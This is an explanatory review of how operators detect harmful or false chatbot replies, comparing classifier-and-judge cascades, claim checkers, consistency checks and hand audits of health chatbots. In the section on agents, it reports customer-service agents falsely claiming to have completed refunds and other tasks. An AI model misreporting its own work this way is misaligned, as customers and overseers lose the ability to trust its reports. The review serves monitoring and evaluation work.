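F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The researchers calculated it for each behaviour before averaging, so the F1 column can't be calculated exactly from the other two. The cascade has the best F1, but an operator for whom misses are much worse than false positives might prefer the judge alone, which missed slightly fewer. The differences are also uncertain, because the test set contained few examples of the rarer behaviours. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.526 and 0.576.

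Adding the classifier reduced sensitivity only from 77.9% to 76%. If the classifier caught 90% of cases and its misses were independent of the judge's, the cascade would catch about 70% (0.90 × 77.9%). The loss was probably smaller because the classifier was trained on labels produced in the same way as the judge's verdicts, so many of the cases it dropped were ones the judge would have missed anyway. This overlap makes the cascade look efficient, but it also means that the classifier is unlikely to reveal the kinds of cases the judge misses.

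For the same reason, loosening the first stage further would find few additional cases. The judge alone missed 22.1% of cases, compared with 23.9% for the cascade, so even a first stage that passed everything would lower the miss rate by only about 2 percentage points. To find many more cases, the researchers would have to improve the judge.

The researchers also set the 90% threshold without the safety margin that conformal risk control adds. On new replies, the first stage could easily catch less than 90%, particularly for behaviours with few labelled examples.

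### Why the savings differ

A question is one reply checked for one behaviour. The classifier cut the questions sent to the judge to 27% of the total on the test set and to about 2.9% on a sample of WildChat.

The difference comes mostly from how common the behaviours are. The test set contained many replies from prompts designed to provoke them, whereas nearly all WildChat replies are ordinary. The 10,066 replies in the WildChat sample produced 80,528 questions, and the classifier sent about 2,300 of them to the judge. At three answers per question, this took about 7,000 judge calls instead of about 242,000.

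Very few of the WildChat replies contain the behaviours, so the 2.9% is also a rough estimate of the first stage's false positive rate per behaviour. Even in a log with no problems, the savings could not rise much above 97% unless the operator raised the threshold and accepted more misses.

### Precision without sensitivity on outside conversations

Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detectors on collections of conversations they had not generated. These had no labels for the eight behaviours, and people checked only flagged replies, so the researchers could estimate precision but not sensitivity.

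One collection, DelusionEval, comes from conversations in which people's delusions played a part. Its public portion contains 177 different chatbot replies, or 1,416 questions at eight per reply. At least one detector flagged 91 of these questions, and a person checked all 91. Precision was 65.6% for the classifier, 88.4% for the judge and 96.6% for the cascade. Nobody checked the other 1,325 questions, although the set was small enough to make this feasible and doing so would have measured sensitivity directly. The same check on the larger, restricted portion, with 6,237 replies, would have meant reading almost 50,000 questions.

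The second collection contains excerpts that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, posted on Reddit. The researchers checked a sample of 100 flags and estimated a precision of 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the classifier, with wide margins of error. The cascade was more precise in both collections, which is good evidence that the judge removes many false flags. Precision would probably be lower in a general log, because both collections contain unusually emotional conversations.

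The results on the Replika excerpts also show how a cascade can hide disagreement between a classifier and a judge. The judge alone flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body, far more than the classifiers did. Of those flagged replies, 77.1% contained actions between asterisks, as in written role-play, compared with 25.1% of the rest. The researchers had left role-play out of the training data. The classifier may have missed real claims in unfamiliar language, or the judge may have treated fiction as real claims. In the cascade, the judge receives only the replies that the classifier flags, so an operator would not notice the disagreement. Running the judge on a small random sample of the replies that the classifier did not flag would reveal it.

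The published figures for WildChat are inconsistent. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of replies for at least one behaviour, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should not flag more than the judge does. The judge's answers vary somewhat between runs, but hardly enough to explain a nearly fourfold difference. Neither figure is reliable enough for planning how many reviewers an operator needs. On the larger portion of DelusionEval, the cascade flagged less than the judge, as expected (14.9% versus 21.5%).

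Flags also came in clusters. In 705 conversations from DelusionEval, after the cascade detected a behaviour in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to detect the same behaviour in the next reply as in an average one. Urging the user to stay was the most persistent behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues suggest using such patterns to follow how a conversation develops, since a single flag is weak evidence of harm. But false positives can cluster too. A detector that mistakes a role-play character's feelings for the chatbot's own may do so in every reply, in which case ten flags would be little better evidence than one.

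### The same threshold on different traffic

The same threshold may flag different shares of two sets of conversations. In a September 2026 study of safety monitors, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. An operator who had planned review time using WildChat would have received at least twice as many flags from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The increase could have come from more real problems, more false alarms, or both. The conversations probably did contain more real problems, because many visitors to the LMSYS website came to test the models' limits. But unfamiliar topics or styles could also have caused false alarms. The number of flags alone doesn't show whether the monitors had become less accurate, so checking this would require labelling a sample of the new traffic.

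### When the second check removes correct flags

In the Microsoft cascade, the judge improved precision with little loss of sensitivity. Şenol and colleagues got a very different result with their detector of attempted fraud. Its first stage, a vote of three small classifiers, raised 192 correct alarms and 27 false ones, and missed 23 cases. The researchers then tried nine LLMs, one at a time, as the judge that checked the alarms.

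The judges withdrew 11% to 59% of the false alarms, but also 2% to 54% of the correct ones. The numbers below follow from the published percentages, for five of the nine judges:

| Judge | False alarms withdrawn | Correct alarms withdrawn | Sensitivity afterwards | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0 of 27 | 0 of 192 | 89% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 of 27 | 4 of 192 | 87% | 89% |
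| GPT-6 Sol | 4 of 27 | 10 of 192 | 85% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 27 | 27 of 192 | 77% | 91% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 16 of 27 | 75 of 192 | 54% | 91% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 14 of 27 | 104 of 192 | 41% | 87% |

Each of these judges withdrew more correct alarms than false ones, partly because there were seven times as many correct alarms to withdraw. In a real log, where most alarms are false, a judge would withdraw many more false alarms than correct ones, but it would still be a weak filter. Claude 5 Sonnet confirmed 61% of the correct alarms and 41% of the false ones, so its confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is correct by only about 1.5. None of the nine judges did better. If 5% of alarms were correct, about 7% of those Claude confirmed would be correct. Nova 2 Lite confirmed a slightly larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones, partly because its provider's content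 filter blocked 36% of its judgments.

The prompt may explain some of this. The judges were told that the conversation had changed direction and were asked whether the change was genuine or fraudulent. They tended to mistake legitimate requests, such as asking for an email address to send documents, for fraud, and they recognised between 0% and 50% of the genuine changes. The judge in the Microsoft cascade had detailed definitions with examples and exceptions, which may have made it better at rejecting false alarms.

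The first stage was also more accurate than the judges at this task, so they were of little use as a second-stage check on it. On 1,000 further conversations from the same source, the first stage caught 96.4% of the attempts and wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations. Ten LLMs that classified the same conversations wrongly flagged between about 23% and 57% of the harmless ones. The small classifiers had learned from labelled examples how to separate attempts from harmless conversations, while the LLMs relied on a broader idea of what is suspicious.

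A single language model, GPT-4-Turbo, generated all of the conversations, so the small classifiers may have benefited from its recurring phrasing. Their advantage could shrink on real conversations. The generated conversations also imitate professional outreach between people rather than exchanges with a chatbot.

Even so, the LLMs' verdicts could help improve classification. If someone could always pick the correct verdict when the first stage and an LLM disagreed, accuracy would rise from 87.5% to between 93.0% and 95.3%. However, it is hard to know which one to trust in those cases.

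Şenol and colleagues had an LLM decide whenever the three small classifiers disagreed, which happened in 14% of conversations. This did not significantly improve the results, and on the 1,000 further conversations it made them significantly worse for three of the five LLMs tested. The rule looked more promising when the small classifiers had only 40 labelled conversations to learn from, although those gains were not statistically significant either. An LLM may therefore be more useful while an operator has few labels. The researchers suggest developing a calibrated method for choosing which unflagged conversations to send to the LLM.

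### Correction, debate and voting between judges

An operator can have several judges assess the same reply instead of giving one detector a veto over another. *DialogGuard* compares a single judge with three arrangements of multiple judges. The test uses replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection with human safety labels, and covers privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. Half of the replies in each category are harmful. A judge scores each reply as 0 (no concern), 1 (mild risk) or 2 (clear violation).

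In the correction method, a second judge sees the first judge's score and reasons, then gives its own score. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 70% of the weight on the first judge's score. In the debate method, one model argues that the reply is harmful and another argues that it is safe, for up to two rounds. A third model scores the debate several times, and the median is the final score. In the voting method, one model judges the reply 10, 20 or 40 times with some randomness in its answers, and the majority judgment is the final one.

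The table gives the sensitivity and false positive rate in four of the categories with a DeepSeek model in every role. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and sensitivity:

| Method | Privacy | Manipulation | Psychological harm | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 70% / 11% | 95% / 41% | 99% / 46% | 92% / 36% |
| Correction | 72% / 8% | 94% / 34% | 98% / 39% | 90% / 18% |
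| Debate | 95% / 46% | 99% / 75% | 100% / 63% | 96% / 43% |
| Vote of ten | 65% / 8% | 95% / 42% | 99% / 46% | 92% / 36% |

Voting made almost no difference, even with 40 votes instead of 10, probably because a model that misinterprets a reply will usually misinterpret it again.

Debate caught the most harmful replies, but much of the gain was what one would expect from a lower threshold. It made the models much more likely to flag a reply but only slightly better, if at all, at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. That second ability can be measured without choosing a threshold by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. Averaged over all five categories, the AUC rose from 0.835 with a single DeepSeek judge to 0.856 with debate. It rose from 0.820 to 0.841 with GPT-4o-mini and fell from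 0.797 to 0.786 with Qwen-Plus.

*DialogGuard* recommends debate for screening, where catching as many cases as possible matters most. But in the test for psychological harm, debate with Qwen-Plus wrongly flagged 93% of the harmless replies, so it would hardly narrow down what reviewers have to read. Everyday conversations may be easier to recognise as harmless than replies from a safety collection, but the rate of false flags would have to fall a long way for debate to be useful in screening. Each debate also takes at least seven model calls, two for the arguments and five for the scores, which is a lot for a first stage that has to examine every reply.

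Correction had the best AUC with all three models: 0.899 with DeepSeek, 0.859 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.861 with Qwen-Plus. With DeepSeek, it mostly removed false positives, halving them for insults, and raised accuracy on discrimination from 89% to 96%. With the other two models, correction could also add flags. On privacy violations, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity rose from 82% to 94%, while its false positive rate rose only from 19% to 20%.

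It is less clear that the second judge causes the improvement. The researchers varied the weights on the two judges' scores from one extreme to the other, and the final scores matched the human labels about equally well throughout, even when the second judge's score had no weight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the first judge to give its reasons, which the single judge does not do. Comparing correction with a single judge that also gives reasons would settle this. If the two did equally well, an operator could skip the second call.

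The test used only single exchanges in English, so none of the four methods had to follow a conversation over several turns. If 1 reply in 1,000 were insulting, only about 1 in 200 of the replies flagged by correction would be insulting.

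## Experiments with detectors of false statements

A detector can learn to recognise the words in an insult, but a false statement usually looks like a true one. The sentence "the museum opened in 1874" reads the same whether or not the date is right, so a detector needs a source of truth to check it against, such as a reference work, a company's documents or a record of what a program did.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers manually checked 50 conversations between people and language models. Most replies gave recommendations or dealt with emotional, political or moral questions. Only 12 contained factual claims, but 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. Some were inaccurate statistics that even reputable sources repeat, so a detector that consulted those sources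 might have missed them.

Several methods can detect false statements, but each misses different errors. Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot can read the company's policy documents. A customer who flies on Friday asks about the yellow fever vaccine, and the chatbot replies, "You can have it the day before you fly and still be protected. One dose lasts for life. Your policy pays up to £100 towards it." The first claim is false because protection takes about ten days to develop. The second is true for most people. The third is false because the policy pays only £60. The reply also omits that the vaccine can be dangerous for people with weakened immune systems.

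### Checking each claim against outside evidence

A claim checker first splits the reply into statements that can be true or false on their own, replacing "it" with "the yellow fever vaccine" and dropping greetings and opinions. It then searches for evidence on each claim, often on the web, and an LLM decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. Finally, the checker flags the reply according to a rule, for example if the evidence contradicts at least one claim. Official travel advice would contradict the claim about the day before the flight and support the one about lifelong protection. A web search would probably find nothing about this customer's £100.

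OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a checker of this kind. The model o3 lists the claims in a reply, then checks them in groups of ten with a browsing tool and marks each as true, false or unsure. For prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a similar grader with web access. The chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect and 20.6% of its replies contained a major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

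People who judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the grader is more useful for comparing models than for measuring exactly how often one is wrong.

An operator must also decide how to treat a statement when the search finds no evidence. To maximise sensitivity, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) flags a statement as an error if sources conflict or are missing, and leaves the final decision to the user. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, instructs its judge not to call a claim false merely because the reference answer doesn't mention it. Treating missing evidence as an error suits a sentinel detector,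 but it would inflate any count of a chatbot's false statements.

Claim checkers can raise many false alarms even when they have a good source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares four ways of retrieving passages from medical guidelines to check answers about heart disease. The best one caught 47 of 59 items with real errors, but an audit showed that only 50.6% of its flags were correct, so counting flags would give about twice the number of false claims it had found. Splitting the guidelines into smaller passages raised the number of false claims caught from 63 to 72 without improving precision. Filtering the passages by section improved precision because it removed text that matched the claim closely but came from the wrong context.

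False alarms also become more likely as replies get longer. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 15% of replies that contain eight claims, all true.

LLM judges also differ in how many claims they reject and why. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three LLMs check whether YouTube videos supported the claims that cited them. GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected only 3.7% to 6.5%. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections were for overstating what the video showed, whereas the other two mostly rejected claims they could not verify. An operator who wants to flag exaggeration should therefore define it in the prompt and check on labelled examples that the judge applies the definition.

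*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) applies claim checking to 1,448 conversations from an experiment on persuasion. An automated checker scored each of 12,681 claims for truthfulness, and 545 (4.3%) scored 50 or below, which counted as inaccurate. But 284 of the 545 scored exactly 50, so counting only scores below 50 would have reduced the share of inaccurate claims to 2.1%. About a quarter of the conversations contained at least one claim at or below 50. An operator who sent every such conversation to reviewers would therefore have a far larger workload than one would expect from the 4.3% figure.

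### Checking against the documents the chatbot was given

If the log includes the documents that the chatbot read, a detector can compare the reply with them instead of searching the web. For the insurer's chatbot, the two sources reveal different errors:

| Claim | Web search | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine protects you the day after you have it | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
| One dose lasts for life | Supported | Not mentioned |
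| The policy pays up to £100 | Nothing found | Contradicted (£60) |

This comparison can catch errors that people would easily miss. In a case from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent reported that a method had improved image captions by 6.2% on a standard measure. The summary of the research paper, which the agent had opened, gave 2.8%.

In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) tried the method at AFAS, a Dutch software company whose support team used a chatbot to draft answers from help documents. Lassche spent a day watching an experienced employee decide which answers to accept, and the researchers turned such decisions into simple automated checks. One looked for menu items and buttons that did not appear in the documents. Another looked for instructions copied almost word for word, which were usually correct. The researchers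 developed the checks on 79 answers that staff had rated from 1 (very untrue) to 5 (very true), and collected 154 more for testing. The system scored only answers to yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions.

The detector gave the lowest score to 55% of the answers that staff had rated very untrue and to 12% of those rated very true. If it had flagged every answer that scored below 3, it would have caught 64% of the very untrue answers but also flagged 21% of the very true ones. These rates are imprecise because the test included few very untrue answers. The published percentages fit a total of either 11 or 22, so the 55% represents 6 or 12 answers.

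The checks mostly compared words, and a current LLM could compare meanings instead. But some failures would remain with any model. If the help documents are wrong or out of date, the detector will approve a false answer that matches them and may flag a true one that doesn't. In the insurance example, the detector would miss the error if it relied on an old policy document that still included the promise of £100. An answer can also match the documents but be wrong for a particular customer, as when AFAS's chatbot gave general advice to a nursing organisation that was subject to different laws.

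A detector also needs a rule for which sentences to check. The checker in *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that offer emotional support, checks factual details in the chatbot's replies against what the user has said and what the chatbot's tools returned. It ignores sympathy and generic coping suggestions. This avoids needlessly flagging sentences like "that sounds exhausting", but a separate detector would have to catch harmful coping advice.

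### Asking the model again

Consistency checks don't need a source of correct answers. The operator asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. This assumes that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well but vary what it makes up.

Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by meaning, so that "ten days" and "a week and a half, roughly" need not count as different only because the words differ. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, a language model first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

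semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the operator asks the chatbot ten times how long before a flight a traveller needs the yellow fever vaccine. The chatbot answers "one day" five times, "ten days" three times and "a month" twice. The entropy of these answers is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The operator flags the original reply if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

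To test a single claim from a longer reply, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 new replies into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy over these three groups. An operator should also check which group is largest, because the entropy is 0 whether all 25 replies support the claim or all contradict it.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it detects only some false statements, known as confabulations. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same output in all ten runs for about 12% of its false answers to a set of reading questions. Answers can also differ in wording but have the same meaning. In *From Tokens to Semantics*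 (2026), the share of false answers for which every new answer had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy was 0 in all of these cases, so no threshold could separate them from consistent true answers.

The model's token probabilities revealed some of these repeated errors. On six of seven test sets, they typically indicated less certainty when the repeated answer was false. But on those six sets, 21% to 56% of the repeated false answers still scored as more certain than the median repeated true answer.

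Repeated errors are especially likely when the chatbot relies on an inaccurate document, since every new answer will draw on the same text. Consistency checks can also flag harmless replies, because a model may recommend a different museum each time without being wrong. The operator must also repeat the question with the original model version, documents and earlier messages, or the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the first reply.

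### Looking for signs of error in later messages

A detector that reads later messages can look for corrections, complaints and repeated questions, then trace them back to the original error. For example, a customer may come back and write, "The clinic says it takes ten days." *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives a prompt for this kind of review. The prompt instructs an LLM to find the earliest false statement and mark later errors that follow from it, with "uncertain" allowed as a verdict.

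Potts and Sudhof found that most failures produce no overt sign. One reason is that 63% of the conversations they studied contained only one message from the user. But even in longer conversations, half of the failures produced no overt sign.

Many complaints are also not about false statements. In *PersonaForge* (2026), an analysis of users' corrections to AI agents, only 316 of roughly 12,000 corrections concerned invented information. Users complained far more often that the agent had lost track of the context, taken the wrong approach or used the wrong format. Users can also be wrong. In the 50 conversations researchers checked by hand, one user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, but warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

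When users do object, their corrections can reveal errors that an LLM judge overlooks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. The same model then revised each faulty answer in two separate runs, one with a simulated user's correction and one without. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with the correction and 86.3% without it. In 205 cases, only the revision with the correction fixed the error. When a stronger model compared the two revisions in these cases, it preferred the correct one just 54.6% of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie.

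When the feedback came from real conversations, the judge preferred the revision that addressed the user's complaint in only 34% of such cases. This figure is less reliable because the automated check of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human judgment. According to an LLM filter, fewer than half of the real complaints would apply to other users with the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than pointing out a false statement.

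### Omissions and errors in mental health replies

Claim checkers also miss omissions, because they examine only what the chatbot wrote. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that tells a user with thoughts of self-harm to talk to a friend or relative, but doesn't provide a crisis line. To find such an omission, a detector needs a standard for what the answer should include. For the yellow fever question, the standard would require a warning about weakened immune systems.

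Hussain and colleagues collected replies from a mental health chatbot and had clinicians, administrators, patients and carers label them. Three people from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They found false statements in 87 of 4,418 replies (2.0%) and omissions in 124 of 3,368 (3.7%).

The paper's summary gives leading LLM judges an accuracy of 52%, although the detailed results give 54.6% for GPT-4o-mini on false statements. This is close to the 50% that a detector would get by never flagging anything, because half of the replies in this test were false. GPT-4o-mini made no false flags but caught only 9.3% of the false replies. GPT-5 and o3 had accuracies of about 94%, but their other scores imply that only about 4% of the replies in their test were false, so never flagging anything would have given about 96%. GPT-5 caught 15.4% of the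 false replies and o3 caught 7.6%. SAC3, a consistency check, caught none.

The researchers propose breaking the judgment into smaller questions. An LLM scores each reply on 15 features in five areas:

- contradictions within the reply
- invented names or relationships
- factual accuracy
- wording that expresses certainty or doubt
- relevance, tone and professional suitability

A conventional classifier then learns from the human labels how to weigh these scores, together with an LLM judge's overall scores for false statements and omissions. The table compares this system with some alternatives on false statements. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and sensitivity, given that half of the replies were false:

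| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 9% | 0% | 0.169 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency check) | 17% | 13% | 0.265 |
| Classifier using simple text statistics | 64% | 30% | 0.661 |
| Classifier using the 15 features and judge scores | 67% | 17% | 0.717 |
| Classifier using one LLM probability and text length | 66% | 15% | 0.727 |

On a public set of mental health conversations, the proposed system reached an F1 of 0.849 for false statements. Omissions were harder to detect, with F1 scores of 0.637 on the researchers' own data and 0.591 on the public set. GPT-4o-mini detected 67% of the omissions in the researchers' data but also flagged 57% of the replies that had no omission.

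Hussain and colleagues attribute the improvement to the features, arguing that LLMs answer narrow questions better than broad ones. The table only partly supports this. A classifier using only simple statistics, such as reply length and the number of hedging words, came close to the full system. One that used a single probability from an LLM and the length of the text did slightly better. Most of the gain over the judges therefore seems to come from training on labelled replies. With only 87 false replies, the differences between the trained classifiers could easily be due to chance.

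The classifiers may also rely on style more than truth. In one reply, the chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed mental health professional. The judge scored the reply 2 out of 10 for false content, while the proposed system estimated a 79% probability of a false statement. When the chatbot made the same claim in a brief aside, "(like me)", the system's estimate was only 0.05%.

Precision would be much lower in a real log. If 2% of replies contained false statements, as in the full collection, a sensitivity of 67% and a false positive rate of 17% would mean that only about 7% of flags were correct. The F1 score would fall from 0.717 to about 0.13. This also undermines the researchers' comparison with individual human annotators, whose average F1 was 0.536, because the annotators' samples apparently contained few errors (some annotators saw none).

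### Agents that wrongly report success

Some false statements concern the chatbot's own actions, such as when an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund but the database contains no record of one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied such "false successes" in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations for airlines, shops and a telecoms company. Software checked whether each agent had made the required changes. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and wrongly claimed success in 616 of those. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter's written reasoning often contained explanations of why an action should have worked rather than checks that it had.

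Advani trained a small classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the conversations. The 10% of conversations it flagged for review as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the strongest LLM judge, which was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier took about a millisecond per conversation, while the judge took about four seconds.

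The gap between 72% and 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the two detectors were tested at different base rates. The published precision and sensitivity imply that about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of conversations are false successes and reviewers read only 10% of conversations, even a perfect judge can recover no more than 22% of the false successes. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the base rate. The classifier was still clearly better by this measure, with an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks compared with 0.64 for the best judge, where 0.5 is chance.

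The judges did badly because they took confident language as evidence of success. They rated conversations that ended with words such as "successfully" as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. Removing the agent's final message raised the best judge's AUC from 0.58 to 0.64, but giving the judge the full task specification did not help further. The classifier had instead learned from labelled examples which wording tended to accompany false claims in these particular tasks. Advani tested older judges, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the results may understate what current models can do.

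Advani identified the false successes partly by searching the agents' final messages for certain phrases, so the classifier could simply have learned to recognise those phrases. But hiding the 30 most important of these words barely changed the results, and a classifier trained without the final messages did almost as well. Advani also tested agents that recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, and a classifier that saw only their sequence of actions reached an AUC of 0.95. Agents that wrongly reported success had often read a lot of data without changing any. However, this second test compared false successes only with failures that the agents had admitted, whereas an operator needs to tell false successes from real ones.

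The word cues carry over well to other models but poorly to other subjects. When Advani left one family of models out of the training data, the classifier's AUC on that family averaged 0.91. When the classifier was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUC fell to 0.67. A simpler word-based classifier scored 0.70, which rose to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject. The cues can also change over time, as a classifier trained on conversations from 2024 scored only 0.73 on newer ones. An operator would therefore need fresh labels for each service and after major updates. There is even less reason to expect the cues to reveal a wrong fact about a vaccine, since the wording of a refund message does not depend on medical knowledge.

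For claims about completed tasks, the operator often has better evidence than the chatbot's wording. If the chatbot reports a refund, a program can look for the refund in the database. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes keeping a signed record of every action an agent takes with its tools and comparing the agent's claims with that record. This would catch a false claim about a refund that the agent never requested. The record must include the result as well as the request, or the detector would approve a claim about a refund that the payment system had rejected.

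## Audits of deployed health chatbots

An audit uses the log of a chatbot in public use, so it covers the questions users asked and the mistakes the chatbot made, whereas a labelled test measures a detector on examples that researchers chose. To find what a detector missed, people still have to read conversations it did not flag.

### Reading everything by hand

The most direct way to find harmful and false statements in a chatbot's logs is to read every conversation. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for Tessa, a chatbot that delivered a programme for women at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa mostly sent replies that the team had written in advance. From December 2019 to May 2020, seven reviewers divided up the transcripts each month. They read more than 150,000 messages in total, about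 two-thirds of them from the chatbot.

The reviewers found that Tessa sometimes praised users' harmful answers. When it asked users to recall feeling good about their bodies, one user described being underweight. Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise such a moment and offered to help them feel that way more often. Another user gave not eating as a goal for healthy eating, and Tessa suggested a pat on the back. These replies are harmless out of context, so a detector that read only the chatbot's messages would probably not have flagged them.

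Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that negative talk about bodies was "only hurting myself", and the phrase triggered a crisis module that asked about suicide. The conversation then repeated itself until the user left and did not return.

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The reviewers, who had helped develop the programme they were checking, found only a few minor errors in Tessa's responses to 26,305 user messages sent after 10 March 2020. They had no written standard for a bad reply and did not measure how often they agreed with one another, so nobody knows how many problems they missed.

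The reading took up to 60 hours, or about 2,600 messages an hour, one every 1.4 seconds. Reviewers could read this fast because the messages were short and many were identical. At that speed, a service with a million messages a day would need nearly 50 people reading full time. Correcting a scripted line fixes every later use of it, but an LLM chatbot writes new replies each time, so reviewers would have to keep reading.

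Small projects still review chatbot transcripts by hand. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health Voice and Chatbot*, two members of the research team read transcripts twice a week to check for missed risks and inaccurate replies. The team did not measure false-positive or miss rates.

### The jAImes audit

Reading a random sample of the conversations that a detector did not flag takes far less time. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check of jAImes, a chatbot that the German foundation Parkinson Stiftung offers free and without registration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks to the user, and Mistral Small 3.2 prepares answers from 221 selected documents. The chatbot's instructions forbid it to diagnose, set doses or change treatment. If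 a user mentions suicide, it should respond supportively and direct them to emergency services.

The foundation launched jAImes after six months of informal testing but without a formal safety study. The audit covered all 2,035 conversations from the 129 days after launch day, from 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. Lange and colleagues call their method CARE-LLM. It has four steps:

1. A separate model, Mistral Medium, reads every conversation, rates it as good, partially adequate or inadequate, and recommends whether a person should review it.
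2. People review the flagged conversations and any that received negative feedback from users.
3. Specialists read a random sample of the conversations rated good, to find out what the model missed.
4. The team sorts the confirmed errors by cause and corrects the chatbot.

The model rated 1,803 conversations as good, 224 as partially adequate and 8 as inadequate. It recommended 212 for review, and negative feedback added another 12. Lange read all the conversations selected for review, excluded those with only minor gaps in the chatbot's knowledge, and passed 45 to two neurologists. The neurologists also read the random sample, 50 conversations each.

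| Group | Conversations | Confirmed critical events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or with negative feedback | 224 | 5 |
| – of which the neurologists assessed | 45 | 5 |
| Rated good | 1,803 | unknown |
| – of which the neurologists assessed | 100 | 4 |

#### What the errors were

Three of the five events in the flagged group involved users with suicidal thoughts. In two of them, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged that it had not followed its crisis protocol closely enough. In the third, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or direct support. In the fourth event, jAImes gave false information about a clinical trial and its lead investigator's workplace. In the fifth, a safety filter cut off an exchange that looked like a jailbreak attempt.

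All four errors in the random sample concerned medicines. The chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease and misstated how long a slow-release form of levodopa works. It also recommended amantadine for tremor, although the drug is not a first-choice treatment, and misidentified a product containing levodopa and carbidopa as selegiline.

Lange and colleagues put these four errors in the same class as the false statement about the trial, "knowledge boundary failures", and conclude that the sample revealed no new type of failure. That is true for a class this broad, but wrong advice about a drug is more likely to harm a patient than a wrong address for a researcher, and the flagged group contained no confirmed drug errors.

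#### How many errors the review missed

Four errors in the sample of 100 conversations suggests roughly 72 among the 1,803 conversations rated good. The 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or 29 to 177 conversations. Reviewers had found five critical events among the flagged conversations. If the estimate of 72 is right, they had found about 6% of the total; the interval gives a range of 3% to 15%.

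Lange and colleagues do not calculate a total, and they warn against adding the five events to the four because the two counts come from different groups. Scaling up the sample before adding avoids that problem, but the result still depends on only four cases and assumes that people applied the same standard to both groups.

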